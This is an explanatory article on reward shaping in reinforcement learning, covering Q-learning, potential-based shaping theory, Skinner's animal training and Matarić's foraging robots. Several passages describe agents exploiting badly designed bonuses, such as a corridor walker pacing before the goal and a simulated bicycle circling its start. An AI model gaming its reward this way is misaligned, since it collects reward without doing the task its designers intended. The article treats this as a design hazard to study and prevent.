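# Reward shaping in robot navigation, bicycle riding and the Prisoner's Dilemma

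## Delayed reward and the idea of shaping

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds extra rewards to a task so that the learner gets useful feedback before it first solves the task. For instance, a robot that earns a reward only for reaching its destination might also earn a small one for every metre it moves closer. The technique takes little effort and often works, but it can also teach the learner something other than the task. Researchers have examined both effects in a few standard problems involving robots and simulated walkers that must find a goal, a simulated bicycle that must stay upright and reach a destination, and players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better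 if both cooperate than if both betray.

### States, actions and returns

At each time step the learner observes a state (the robot's position, say), picks an action, receives a reward, which is always a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy. One attempt at the task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define the learner's objective as the largest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones weighted less:

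G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how steeply the weights on later rewards fall. Its value matters a good deal when rewards come late. A reward that arrives on the hundredth step is multiplied by about 0.37 if γ is 0.99, but by only about 0.00003 if γ is 0.9.

The base reward is the reward that defines the task, before any other reward is added. Designers have some freedom in choosing it, and small choices have large effects. A robot in a maze might lose one point for every step until it escapes, and a robot that collects empty cans might earn one point per can and nothing otherwise. In an exercise in the textbook, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. The robot never gets better at escaping, because every run that ends in escape has a return of exactly 1, so a quick exit earns no more than a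 slow one.

Many learners work by keeping a table of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the learner's estimate of the return from taking that action there. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects one entry of the table after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and action just left behind, r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The first two terms in the bracket make up a fresh estimate of the return: the reward in hand plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one. A close relative, Sarsa, differs in one term:

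Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′ is the action that the learner actually takes next, whether or not it is the best one. The difference shows up because learners must explore. A common scheme takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action otherwise. Sutton and Barto compare the two rules on a grid with a cliff along one edge, where one action in ten is random. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, and now and then falls off it. Sarsa, whose estimates include the cost of the random steps, settles on a longer path further from the drop and collects more reward during training.

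Both rules can be extended with eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent states and actions. These traces let a single reward correct the estimates for many earlier steps at once.

### Why sparse rewards are slow

A base reward is sparse if it is zero, or some other constant, almost everywhere except at success or failure. Until the learner first succeeds by chance, its Q-values hold no information about where success lies, and its behaviour is roughly a random walk.

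A corridor shows the cost. Number its cells from 0 to n, start the walker at cell 0, and put the only reward in cell n. In every cell the walker steps forward or back with equal chance, except in cell 0, where the end wall leaves it only the step forward. Let d(k) be the average number of steps it takes to get from cell k to cell k + 1 for the first time. From cell 0 this is 1. From any later cell the walker spends one step, and half the time that step takes it backwards, after which it must first regain cell k and then try again:

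d(k) = 1 + ½ [ d(k − 1) + d(k) ], and so d(k) = d(k − 1) + 2

The average number of steps needed to get from each cell to the next is therefore 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the first n odd numbers add up to n². A random walker takes 10,000 steps on average to cross a corridor that could be crossed in 100. Most of those steps are spent advancing through the later cells, and the last cell alone takes 199 on average.

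Learning is still slow after the walker first reaches the goal. If all Q-values began at zero, the one-step rules above change only the value of the final step into the goal. If the next run went straight there, it would change the value of the step before that one, and each further direct run would extend the change back through the corridor by one more cell. Eligibility traces largely remove this delay. They don't shorten the initial search, because there is no reward to spread until the walker has found one.

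The corridor is also an easy example, since a wrong step sets the walker back only one cell. If every wrong step sent the walker back to the beginning, it would need n correct choices in a row, like a run of n heads from a fair coin. The average wait would be 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps, or 2,046 for a corridor of only ten cells. Tasks in which a robot must carry out a fixed sequence of behaviours are closer to this second corridor. In *Reinforcement-Driven Shaping of Sequence Learning in Neural Dynamics*, Luciw, Kazerounian and colleagues put the chance of hitting on a given sequence of m behaviours, out of n available, at 1/nᵐ. On a physical robot each try takes real time, and the robot may break before one succeeds.

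### Adding a reward

The obvious remedy is to reward the learner for something that happens sooner. A shaping reward, F, is an extra reward that the designer adds to the base reward r, so that the learner trains on r + F. Every F is based on a heuristic, a rule of thumb about what counts as progress, such as that being nearer the goal is better, or that being upright is better than being tilted. The heuristic need not be exactly right, but it must give information about states where the base reward gives none. In the corridor, a bonus for each forward step lets the walker learn from its first move.

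Luciw and colleagues tested how intermediate rewards affect the learning of a sequence. Their learner had four behaviours, and the rewarded sequence was five behaviours long, so a random guess would succeed about once in 1,024 tries. In one condition the learner received a reward only after completing the sequence, and in the other it received one after each correct step beyond the first. The researchers ran 100 trials of each condition and tracked the share of states in which the learner's highest-valued action was the correct one. Learners with intermediate rewards improved much faster on average. Without those rewards, and with exploration that decreased quickly, more than half of the runs never found the sequence. These were ideal conditions for shaping, because the designer of the intermediate rewards already knew the entire solution. In most tasks worth learning, the designer has only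 a rough idea of what counts as progress.

### Skinner's animals

The term "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour he wanted. He faced the same problem as in the corridor example. *A brief survey of operant behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) explains that a response must first occur for some other reason before a trainer can reinforce it, and that a complex response may never occur by itself.

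Skinner described successive approximation in a 1938 book, but according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. He and two students wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they began to reward anything that faintly resembled a swipe, at first just looking at the ball, and then required closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was bouncing the ball off the walls of its box.

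In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), Skinner gave instructions for training animals at home. To teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, the trainer first rewards any movement, then only turns towards the cupboard, then only steps nearer to it, and finally only movements that bring the nose close to the handle. Skinner thought that even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes. He also insisted on rewarding quickly, because a delay of one second destroys much of a reward's effect. Nobody can deliver food that fast, so the trainer first pairs food with a clicking noise until the click itself works as a reward. Sutton and Barto compare the click to the learner's own value estimates, which evaluate an action immediately, long before the real reward arrives.

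The article was bolder than Skinner's experience warranted. Peterson reports in *The World's First Look at Shaping* that Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote it. *Look* magazine asked for proof and brought him a Dalmatian named Agnes, and in twenty minutes he had her running up a wall. Peterson attributes some of this to luck, since Dalmatians are keen jumpers and the stripes Skinner had taped to the wall to judge how high she got probably gave her something to aim at.

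Machine learning took from Skinner the idea of rewarding approximations, but mostly left behind the moving criterion. Once the dog reliably faces the cupboard, the trainer stops rewarding it for that, and the dog has to do something better to get fed. A typical shaping reward in machine learning is a fixed formula that the designer writes before training. The program adds it to the base reward in every episode, so the agent keeps receiving rewards for early approximations throughout training.

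### When the bonus outbids the goal

That difference can determine what the learner ends up doing. Take the corridor of 100 steps again, with γ = 0.99, a base reward of 1 at the far end, and a shaping reward of 1 for every forward step and nothing for a backward one. A walker one cell short of the goal collects 2 if it steps in, and the episode ends. If it instead keeps stepping back and then forward forever, it collects 0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + …, or nearly 50. The best policy under the shaped reward is therefore to walk 99 cells and then pace back and forth in front of the goal forever. Such a loop is a reward cycle, meaning that each pass yields net shaping reward without any progress on the task.

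An easy fix in the corridor is a penalty of 1 for every backward step, so that the walker gains nothing by pacing back and forth. Potential-based shaping generalizes this fix by computing the shaping reward F from a score for each state. But in a task with more dimensions, a designer may not notice such a loop until the learner has found it.

Sutton and Barto are wary of supplemental rewards for this reason. They think the reward should specify what to achieve and not how to achieve it. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even if it loses the game. They would rather put the designer's hunch into the initial value estimates, which experience can then overwrite, though they add that this won't always speed up learning. Their advice is sound as a default, but experiments are needed to show how often supplemental rewards cause the feared harm and how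 much they help when they don't.

### Easier tasks and altered physics

"Shaping" has two other meanings in the literature, neither of which involves changing the final task's reward. In one, the trainer orders tasks from easy to hard. In the corridor, the trainer would start the walker next to the goal and move the starting point back as it learns. A random walker that starts in cell 99 first reaches cell 100 after 199 steps on average, compared with 10,000 from cell 0.

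The trainer may also change the physics of the task. Tilting the corridor so that a random step goes forward six times in ten reduces the average from 10,000 steps to 488, and the trainer can then level the floor gradually. A simulated bicycle can likewise start out hard to tip over. Sutton and Barto use "shaping" for changes over time in either the reward or the dynamics, which is closer to Skinner's usage than to that of most work on fixed bonuses. A learner trained on easier tasks or with altered physics finishes its training on the real task with the real reward, so no leftover bonus can distort its aim. The danger is instead that habits that suited the easy version may fit the hard one badly.

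Any of these methods can look better than it is if the experimenter tracks the wrong measure. From the start of the corridor, the pacing walker earns a shaped return of about 81, while a walker that goes straight to the goal earns about 64, yet the pacing walker earns no base reward. A rise in shaped reward is therefore no evidence that the learner is getting better at the task. Every case must be judged by how much faster the learner learned than the same learner without the help, and by whether it still learned the behaviour the designer wanted.

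## Grid-world navigation: shaping with distance to the goal

A grid world is a board of squares on which a learner moves one square at a time, usually towards a goal square. It extends the corridor to two dimensions, and the natural heuristic stays the same: squares nearer the goal are better. The fix for pacing carries over too: a step away must cost as much as a step closer earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this fix into a general recipe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the shaping reward

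F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the base reward. This is potential-based shaping. In a grid the simplest potential is the distance to the goal with a minus sign, Φ = −d, so a square three steps away has a potential of −3 and the goal has 0. Without discounting, each step closer then earns 1 and each step away costs 1.

Ng and colleagues proved that a shaping reward of this form never changes which policies are best, even when the potential is poorly chosen. The idea predates its use in machine learning. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a chapter of online lecture notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

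### Why the ranking of policies survives

Follow the learner along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up its shaping rewards with the usual discount:

[ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + γ [ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + γ² [ γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) ] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later potential except the last. The sum telescopes, and after T steps all that remains is

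γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first of these terms also vanishes. If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends in a final state, the designer gives that state a potential of zero. Either way, the shaping rewards add −Φ(s₀) to the return.

That amount depends only on where the learner started, so a good policy, a bad policy and a random walk all receive the same sum. The cancellation happens on every run, so it also holds on average when moves have random outcomes. Suppose that from a square with potential −10 one policy has an expected base return of 0.6 and another has 0.4. Shaping raises these to 10.6 and 10.4, leaving their order and the gap between them unchanged. Shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*,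 a set of lecture slides on the paper. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best in the shaped task also does so in the original.

Klassen also gives the proof in terms of Q-values, which is closer to what a learner computes. Let Q* stand for the Q-values of the best policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each action to the values available one step later:

Q*(s, a) = average of [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

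The average runs over the states s′ to which the action may lead. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the bracket:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The reward in the bracket is now r + F, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and Q* − Φ solves it. Shaping therefore subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the true value of every action in a state, and the best action stays the same.

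### Loops and standing still

With γ = 1, a learner that returns to its starting square has collected Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 in shaping reward, whatever route it took. Klassen illustrates this with a row of four states, a reward of −1 for every step and a reward of 100 at the end. A designer adds 3 for each step to the right. Stepping right and then left now earns 2 − 1 = 1 per round, and since there is no discount, enough rounds will earn more than any goal reward. (The well-known real case is a simulated bicycle that circled its starting point.) If the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, steps to the right still earn the extra 3, but steps to the left lose 3. Each round then earns −2, the same as in the base task.

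With a discount, the learner can earn shaping reward by standing still. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and Φ = −d, and that the learner walks into a wall ten squares from the goal and stays where it is. Its shaping reward is 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1, and it earns another 1 each time it does this. In general, standing still at distance d earns (1 − γ)d per step. This technically meets the definition of a reward cycle, but it does no harm.

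A learner that stands still forever collects discounted shaping rewards of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which total 10. A learner that walks straight to the goal gets 1.9 for its first step, 1.8 for its second and so on down to 1 for its last, and the discounted total is again 10. Both totals equal −Φ(start), as they must, but only the learner that walks also collects the base reward at the goal. The reward of 1 for standing still only makes up for delaying the other shaping rewards. A learner that waits one step gets its remaining 10 one step later, when it is worth only 9, and the 1 makes up the difference. Nothing makes up for the delay in the goal reward, so waiting lowers the learner's total return.

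Under a potential, single steps around a cycle may earn shaping reward. The telescoping sum guarantees only that a policy cannot raise its total return by looping. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes this point in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, correcting the common claim that a cycle earns no shaping reward.

An untrained learner, however, receives one reward at a time rather than the total, and some of these rewards encourage the wrong move. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that negative potentials can reward small steps backwards. Here, a step from distance 10 to distance 11 earns 0.9 × (−11) + 10 = 0.1, and backward steps from further out earn more. The forward step from distance 10 earns 1.9, so a learner that tries both will learn that forward is better. But if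 all its Q-values start at zero and it steps back first, it will for a time prefer that move to the ones it hasn't tried. A discount factor closer to 1 makes these misleading rewards rarer. With γ = 0.99, backward steps earn a positive amount only from distances above 99.

### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces exactly. If no potential yields a given shaping reward F, then there are some transition probabilities and some base reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. F therefore does damage in at least one task, but not necessarily in the task at hand.

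In the corridor of 100 steps, with γ = 0.99 and a goal reward of 1, a bonus for forward steps alone can change the best policy. No potential can produce such a bonus. When the bonus was 1, the best policy was to pace back and forth. When it is 0.01, pacing is worth about 0.5 and stepping into the goal is worth 1.01, so the best policy still goes to the goal. Pacing becomes better once the bonus exceeds about 0.02. It also becomes better if the bonus stays at 0.01 and the goal reward falls to 0.1, because stepping into the goal is then worth 0.11 and pacing is still worth about 0.5. A designer who uses such a bonus must therefore check it against the size of the goal reward, the discount and the layout, whereas a potential preserves the best policy without this check.

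The original converse also assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so that any state might lead directly to any other. Few real tasks meet this assumption. In a grid world, for example, the designer knows that no move jumps across the board. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that such knowledge mostly doesn't make more kinds of bonus safe. They describe what the designer knows as a map of allowed transitions, and ask which shaping rewards are safe for every base reward and every set of transition probabilities consistent with the map. For continuing, discounted tasks with bounded rewards, still only potential-based shaping is safe, provided that whenever two different states can follow the current one, two different actions could lead to them. A grid with walls in unknown places meets this condition.

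A designer has many more reward changes to choose from only when the task is fully known. For a single task with known transitions, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises every reward change that preserves the optimal policies, of which potential-based shaping is only one part. But a designer who knows the transitions that well can often compute a good policy directly.

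### A corridor with a perfect potential

The theorem holds for every potential, but potentials differ greatly in how much they help. The ideal one is the value of each state under the best policy.

Suppose a corridor has a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. A learner at distance d that walks straight to the goal receives the reward on its d-th step, so the value of its position is 0.9^(d−1). Let Φ equal this value everywhere except at the goal, where it is zero. The total reward for a step, base plus shaping, is then as follows.

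| Distance to goal | Potential | Total reward, step forward | Total reward, step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.190 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.139 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0 | −0.074 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 0 | −0.009 |

For example, a step back from distance 3 to distance 4 gives 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. A correct step from distance 3 to distance 2 gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. The last step also totals 0, because the goal reward of 1 cancels the subtracted potential of 1.

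The learner can therefore recognize every mistake immediately. With this potential, the best return from every state is zero, so one step is enough to judge an action, and the learner doesn't have to wait for information about the goal to spread back through its Q-values. Bahrpeyma relates this to Laud and DeJong (2003), who describe shaping as a way to shorten the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward (here, one).

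The last column also shows that the penalty for a wrong step fades with distance at the same rate as the value. At distance 30 it is less than one hundredth, and a learner with noisy rewards might need many tries to detect it. The potential −d doesn't fade in this way, but it brings the odd rewards for idling and retreating described above.

A designer who already knew these values would not need a learner. Klassen's practical advice, based on the calculation, is to look for a potential that at least roughly approximates the value of each state. Distance to the goal is an obvious candidate, and the 1999 experiments tested it.

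### The experiments of 1999

Ng and colleagues used a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. According to Klassen, the learner could try to move in any of the four compass directions. The attempt succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise the learner moved in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of -1, and rewards were not discounted, so the best policy reached the goal in the fewest steps on average.

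The potential came from an estimate of that number. From most squares a random step brings no progress on average, so an attempt to move towards the goal gains about 0.8 squares. A goal d squares away, counted along rows and columns (the Manhattan distance), should take about d/0.8 attempts. Since each attempt costs 1, the value of the square is about

Φ₀ = −d / 0.8

The researchers compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀ as the potential, and with half of Φ₀. The half-strength version tests what happens when the designer has the right idea for the potential but gets its scale wrong, which is common.

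Without shaping, an attempt to move towards the goal and an attempt to move directly away from it both earn −1. At half strength they average −0.5 and −1.5, and at full strength they average 0 and −2. A good move at full strength therefore averages zero, as in the perfect corridor, even though moves here are noisy. The half-strength potential favours moves towards the goal everywhere but accounts for only half of the remaining step penalties, so the learner has to learn the other half by itself.

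A harder version of the task had subgoals. The grid contained numbered flags, and the learner had to visit flags 1 to 4 in order before it went to the goal. The state therefore had to record how many flags the learner had already collected. Here the designer's estimate was cruder:

Φ₀ = −( (5 − n − 0.5) / 5 ) t

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The journey has five legs. After n flags, 5 − n of them remain, and the 0.5 presumably allows for the part of the current leg that the learner has already covered. With no flags the potential is −0.9t, and each flag raises it by 0.2t. The shaping reward is therefore a payment of 0.2t at each flag, a final 0.1t at the goal, and nothing in between. The payments add up to 0.9t, which is −Φ₀ at the start. Since the learner can collect each flag only once, it can't earn a payment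 twice by walking in circles over the same flag. Ng and colleagues also tried a second potential with a finer estimate of the remaining steps.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* reports "substantial reductions in learning time" in its abstract for both distance and subgoal heuristics. The result is believable, but the test was easy. In a grid without obstacles, Manhattan distance ranks neighbouring squares correctly, so a learner that only followed the heuristic would already behave well. The subgoal potential is better evidence, because the learner still has to find its own way from each flag to the next.

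### Shaping as a starting guess

The theorem explains why potential-based shaping is safe, but not why it would speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003) offered a reason in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two learners. One receives shaping rewards based on Φ and starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a). The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, they make identical changes to their Q-values at every step.

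The proof is by induction. At the outset neither learner has changed anything, so the changes agree. Suppose they agree up to some step, and write Δ(s, a) for the change made so far to an entry. When the learners take action a in state s and arrive in s′, Q-learning corrects the shaped learner's entry in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

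and the unshaped learner's entry in proportion to

r + γ maxₐ′ [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

In the second expression, Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so we can move it outside the maximum as γΦ(s′). The two errors are then equal term by term, and so are the new changes.

In the corridor, an unshaped learner whose table starts at the true values has 0.81 for both actions at distance 3. If it steps back to distance 4, where its best value is 0.729, its error is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. A shaped learner whose table starts at zero has the same error for that step, because its reward is −0.154 and its table values are all zero.

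The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Both learners therefore choose each action with the same probability if their rule for picking actions depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state. Such rules include always acting greedily, acting greedily except for occasional random moves, and softmax, which picks actions with higher Q-values more often. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa and to versions with eligibility traces. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for a learner that replaces the table with a neural network, or for one whose choices depend on the absolute size of its Q-values. Müller and Kudenko add that the result fails if the potential changes during training.

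Within those limits, adding the potential to a table's initial Q-values is equivalent to shaping the reward with it, so a designer can get the full benefit of shaping by doing this before training and leaving the reward unchanged. Wiewiora recommends this for tasks with discrete states. Sutton and Barto also prefer to put the designer's guesses in the initial values.

The equivalence also explains why shaping can speed up learning. The shaping rewards add only the information in the potential, which the designer wrote down in advance. A shaped learner is faster when this gives it a better initial guess than the default, and slower when the guess is worse. If a long wall stands between the learner and the goal, for instance, the distance potential overrates the squares just in front of the wall. The learner goes to those squares first and must lower their values through experience before it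 takes the route around the wall. The theorem ensures that this route is still the best policy, but it does not limit how long the learner takes to find it.

Starting values also affect how a learner explores. Wiewiora cites earlier work by Koenig and Simmons on tasks with a goal to reach. If Q-values start below their true level, the time needed to find the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start above it, and moves have no random element, the time grows only polynomially. When a Q-value is too high, trying the action lowers it, so the learner moves on to something new, whereas a Q-value that is too low rises after the first attempt, so the learner repeats the action. A potential shifts the starting values, so it can move them from too low to too high, or the reverse.

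Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of the starting Q-values on a 25 by 25 grid, with a reward only at the goal and the true values as the potential. Even with this ideal potential, Q-learning failed to converge within 100,000 steps when the Q-values started at −1 or 1. When they started at zero, it learned fast but took much longer to settle, because a correct step has a value of zero in the shaped task and so looks no better than an untried one. A small offset fixed this. The paper gives the offset as 0.01, but its argument implies a value slightly below zero, which would make a correct step look better than untried ones as soon as the learner took it.

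The failure at −1 is easy to reproduce by hand in the corridor with γ = 0.9. A learner at distance 30 takes a step back and receives −0.009. Its new estimate for that step is −0.009 + 0.9 × (−1), or about −0.91, which is higher than the −1 of the steps it hasn't tried, so it keeps stepping back. The shaping reward correctly penalizes the step, but it is too small to offset the table's poor initial values.

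Müller and Kudenko derive a rule from this. On a learner's first visit to a state, a move's Q-value rises relative to those of the untried moves only if its total reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting Q-value. In the noisy grid of 1999, where γ is 1, the threshold is zero. A successful step towards the goal totals −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 at full strength, which is above the threshold, and −1 + 0.625 = −0.375 at half strength, which is below it. A learner that starts with equal Q-values everywhere would therefore repeat a good step straight away at full strength, but at half strength it would first try the other moves from that square. It would still find them worse, so half strength slows learning but doesn't steer the learner towards worse moves.

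Their remedy for a mismatch is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. They tried it on a square grid with γ = 0.95, using a potential that rose steeply as the Manhattan distance to the goal fell, and tables that started at −1, 0 or 1. When the only reward was at the goal, learning converged quickly with one constant for each starting value. With the other constants, performance didn't improve within 250,000 steps. Wiewiora's result explains this pattern, because the successful constant cancels the starting value. All three successful learners are therefore equivalent to the same unshaped learner, whose table starts at the original potential. The unsuccessful learners are equivalent to ones whose tables start too high or too low by a fixed amount. When every step gave a reward of −1 instead, only one constant worked for each starting value, and even then some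 of the five runs never converged.

The equivalence no longer strictly applies when a neural network replaces the table, but constants still matter. Müller and Kudenko trained such a network on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and the potential was the car's speed. Of the constants they tried, only 0 and 1 produced policies that reliably solved the task. The best policies came from 1, which offsets the penalty for a step.

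## Foraging robots: rewards for subgoals and progress

Trials on physical robots are slow, sensors are often wrong, and other robots may get in the way. Maja Matarić worked under these conditions at MIT in the early 1990s, when she had small wheeled robots learn to collect pucks and carry them home. Her doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), describes the experiments in detail. She also presented the method in a 1994 conference paper, *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, and a 1997 journal article, *Reinforcement Learning in the Multi-Robot Domain*. This work preceded the 1999 theorem on potentials, and she designed her rewards by judgement.

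### Sixteen conditions and four behaviours

Each robot had a gripper, bump and infrared sensors, and a radio that let it estimate its position and detect other robots nearby. Up to four robots worked at once in a pen so small that they often blocked each other.

Matarić gave the robots four ready-made behaviours: wandering, dispersing (moving away from other robots), homing and resting. She also built in three reflexes. A robot grasped any puck that came between its fingers, dropped it on reaching the home region, and steered away from obstacles. The robots had to learn only which of the four behaviours to run in each situation.

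A robot distinguished situations by four yes-or-no conditions: whether it was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was night. An internal clock alternated days with shorter nights to give the robots time to rest. The conditions had 16 combinations, and with four behaviours for each, the robot had to rank 64 pairs of situation and behaviour. A table with a row for every position in the pen would have been far larger.

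Matarić worked out the correct policy by hand, using data from earlier experiments in which she had programmed the robots to forage, and checked that it did better than the alternatives. It comes down to a few rules:

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| At home at night | Rest | 4 |
| Away from home with a puck | Go home | 4 |
| Away from home at night, no puck, no robot near | Go home | 1 |
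| At home by day, no puck, another robot near | Disperse | 1 |
| All others | Wander | 6 |

### Rewards for events

The obvious base reward for this task is given each time a robot delivers a puck. This reward is sparse, because a robot may wander for minutes before it finds a puck and must then carry it home. Matarić therefore gave a robot a positive reward for picking up a puck, for dropping one at home, and for being at home when the night ended. The robot received a negative reward for dropping a puck anywhere else and for being away from home when the night ended.

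To learn from these rewards, the robot kept a running total for each pair of condition c and behaviour b:

A(c, b) = sum of all rewards received so far while running b in c

All 64 totals started at 50. A robot ran a behaviour until an event occurred, such as a change in one of its four conditions. It then added the reward to the total for the current pair and chose again. It chose a behaviour it had not yet tried in that condition or, if it had tried them all, the one with the highest total.

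This rule is simpler than Q-learning. It has no discount and no term for the value of what comes next, so a reward counts only towards the behaviour that was running when it arrived. Delivering a puck raises the total for homing with a puck, but not for the wandering that found it. Wandering needs its own reward, which comes from picking up a puck.

### Progress estimators

Rewarded events can still be far apart. In a short summary of the work, *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), Matarić points out that rewarding several goals is not enough if each goal takes a complex sequence of actions. She therefore added two progress estimators, rewards that the robot receives while a behaviour is running, according to whether it is getting nearer its subgoal.

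The homing estimator was active whenever a robot carried a puck:

R_H = p if the robot has moved nearer home, −q if it has moved farther away, 0 otherwise

The other was active whenever another robot was near:

R_I = u if the distance to the other robot has grown, −v otherwise

The constants p, q, u and v are positive, but the thesis does not specify their values. A robot that stands still with a puck gets nothing from R_H, but one that stands still next to another robot loses v each time. The robot's full reward was the sum of the event rewards, R_H, and R_I.

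Matarić expected the estimators to help with two kinds of misleading reward. The first is a lucky success. Suppose a robot carrying a puck is wandering, swerves to avoid an obstacle and ends up in the home region. Wandering then gets the reward for delivery, and without other information the robot would need many more trips to learn that this was luck. With R_H, wandering has also received a penalty each time it took the robot away from home, whereas homing receives p almost all the way. The second is a sensor error, which may report a bad event during a good behaviour, but steady progress rewards outweigh one false penalty.

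Matarić also used the estimators to decide when a robot should give up. After a fixed period without progress, the robot ended its current behaviour and chose another. Otherwise, a robot wandering with a puck might go on for a long time without any event, and because wandering could always bring it home in the next minute, nothing would prompt it to try something else. A plain time limit would also have forced a switch, but it would have interrupted a robot that was making steady progress home from the far side of the pen.

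### How much of the policy the robots learned

Matarić compared three rewards on four robots, running 20 trials of 15 minutes for each reward. She left out runs with persistent sensor failures. She scored each trial by the share of the correct policy that the robot had learned by the end.

| Reward | Learning rule | Share of the correct policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | Q-learning | At most 1/3 |
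| Several events | Running totals | At least 1/2 (about 60% on average) |
| Several events and both progress estimators | Running totals | At least 2/3 |

If the score counts the top-ranked behaviour in each condition, a robot choosing at random would get about a quarter right, so rewarding delivery alone taught the robots little. Matarić reports that in every trial they learned the same few pairs of condition and behaviour, the ones that led directly to a reward.

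The gap between rewarding delivery alone and rewarding several events is hard to interpret because the learning rule changed along with the reward. The scoring also put the delivery reward at a disadvantage. Five of the 16 correct answers concern going home or resting at night, and a robot rewarded only for delivering pucks has no reason to do either, so even a perfect learner could get those five right only by luck. Only the robots with event rewards were rewarded for being at home when the night ended, and that reward is better seen as part of the task than as a hint about how to do it.

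Adding the progress estimators is the fairer test, because the event rewards and the learning rule stayed the same. But the estimators both rewarded the robots and ended behaviours that were not making progress. Either change could account for the improvement, and Matarić did not test them separately.

Her observations during the trials do suggest that the estimators helped where they applied. The robots quickly learned what to do when carrying a puck, and their totals for those conditions tended not to oscillate, even though radio delays often gave them wrong positions. They took longer to learn how to find pucks, for which there was no estimator, and those totals oscillated at first. Some gaps in the policy arose because the robots had few chances to learn what to do. For example, a robot seldom carried a puck past another robot just as night fell.

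When three or four robots learned at once, each generally took longer to learn, whichever reward it received. Dispersing was the exception, because robots in a crowd got more practice at it.

In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch later compared reward functions, using Q-learning throughout. His robots sorted coloured objects into matching bins, choosing among six behaviours based on nine yes-or-no features. One reward function rewarded a robot only for its own deliveries. Another followed Matarić's design and rewarded robots for picking up objects, carrying them towards the bin and delivering them. Balch left out the estimator for avoiding other robots because his behaviours already included avoidance. He ran thousands of simulated trials with teams of one to eight robots and counted the objects they collected.

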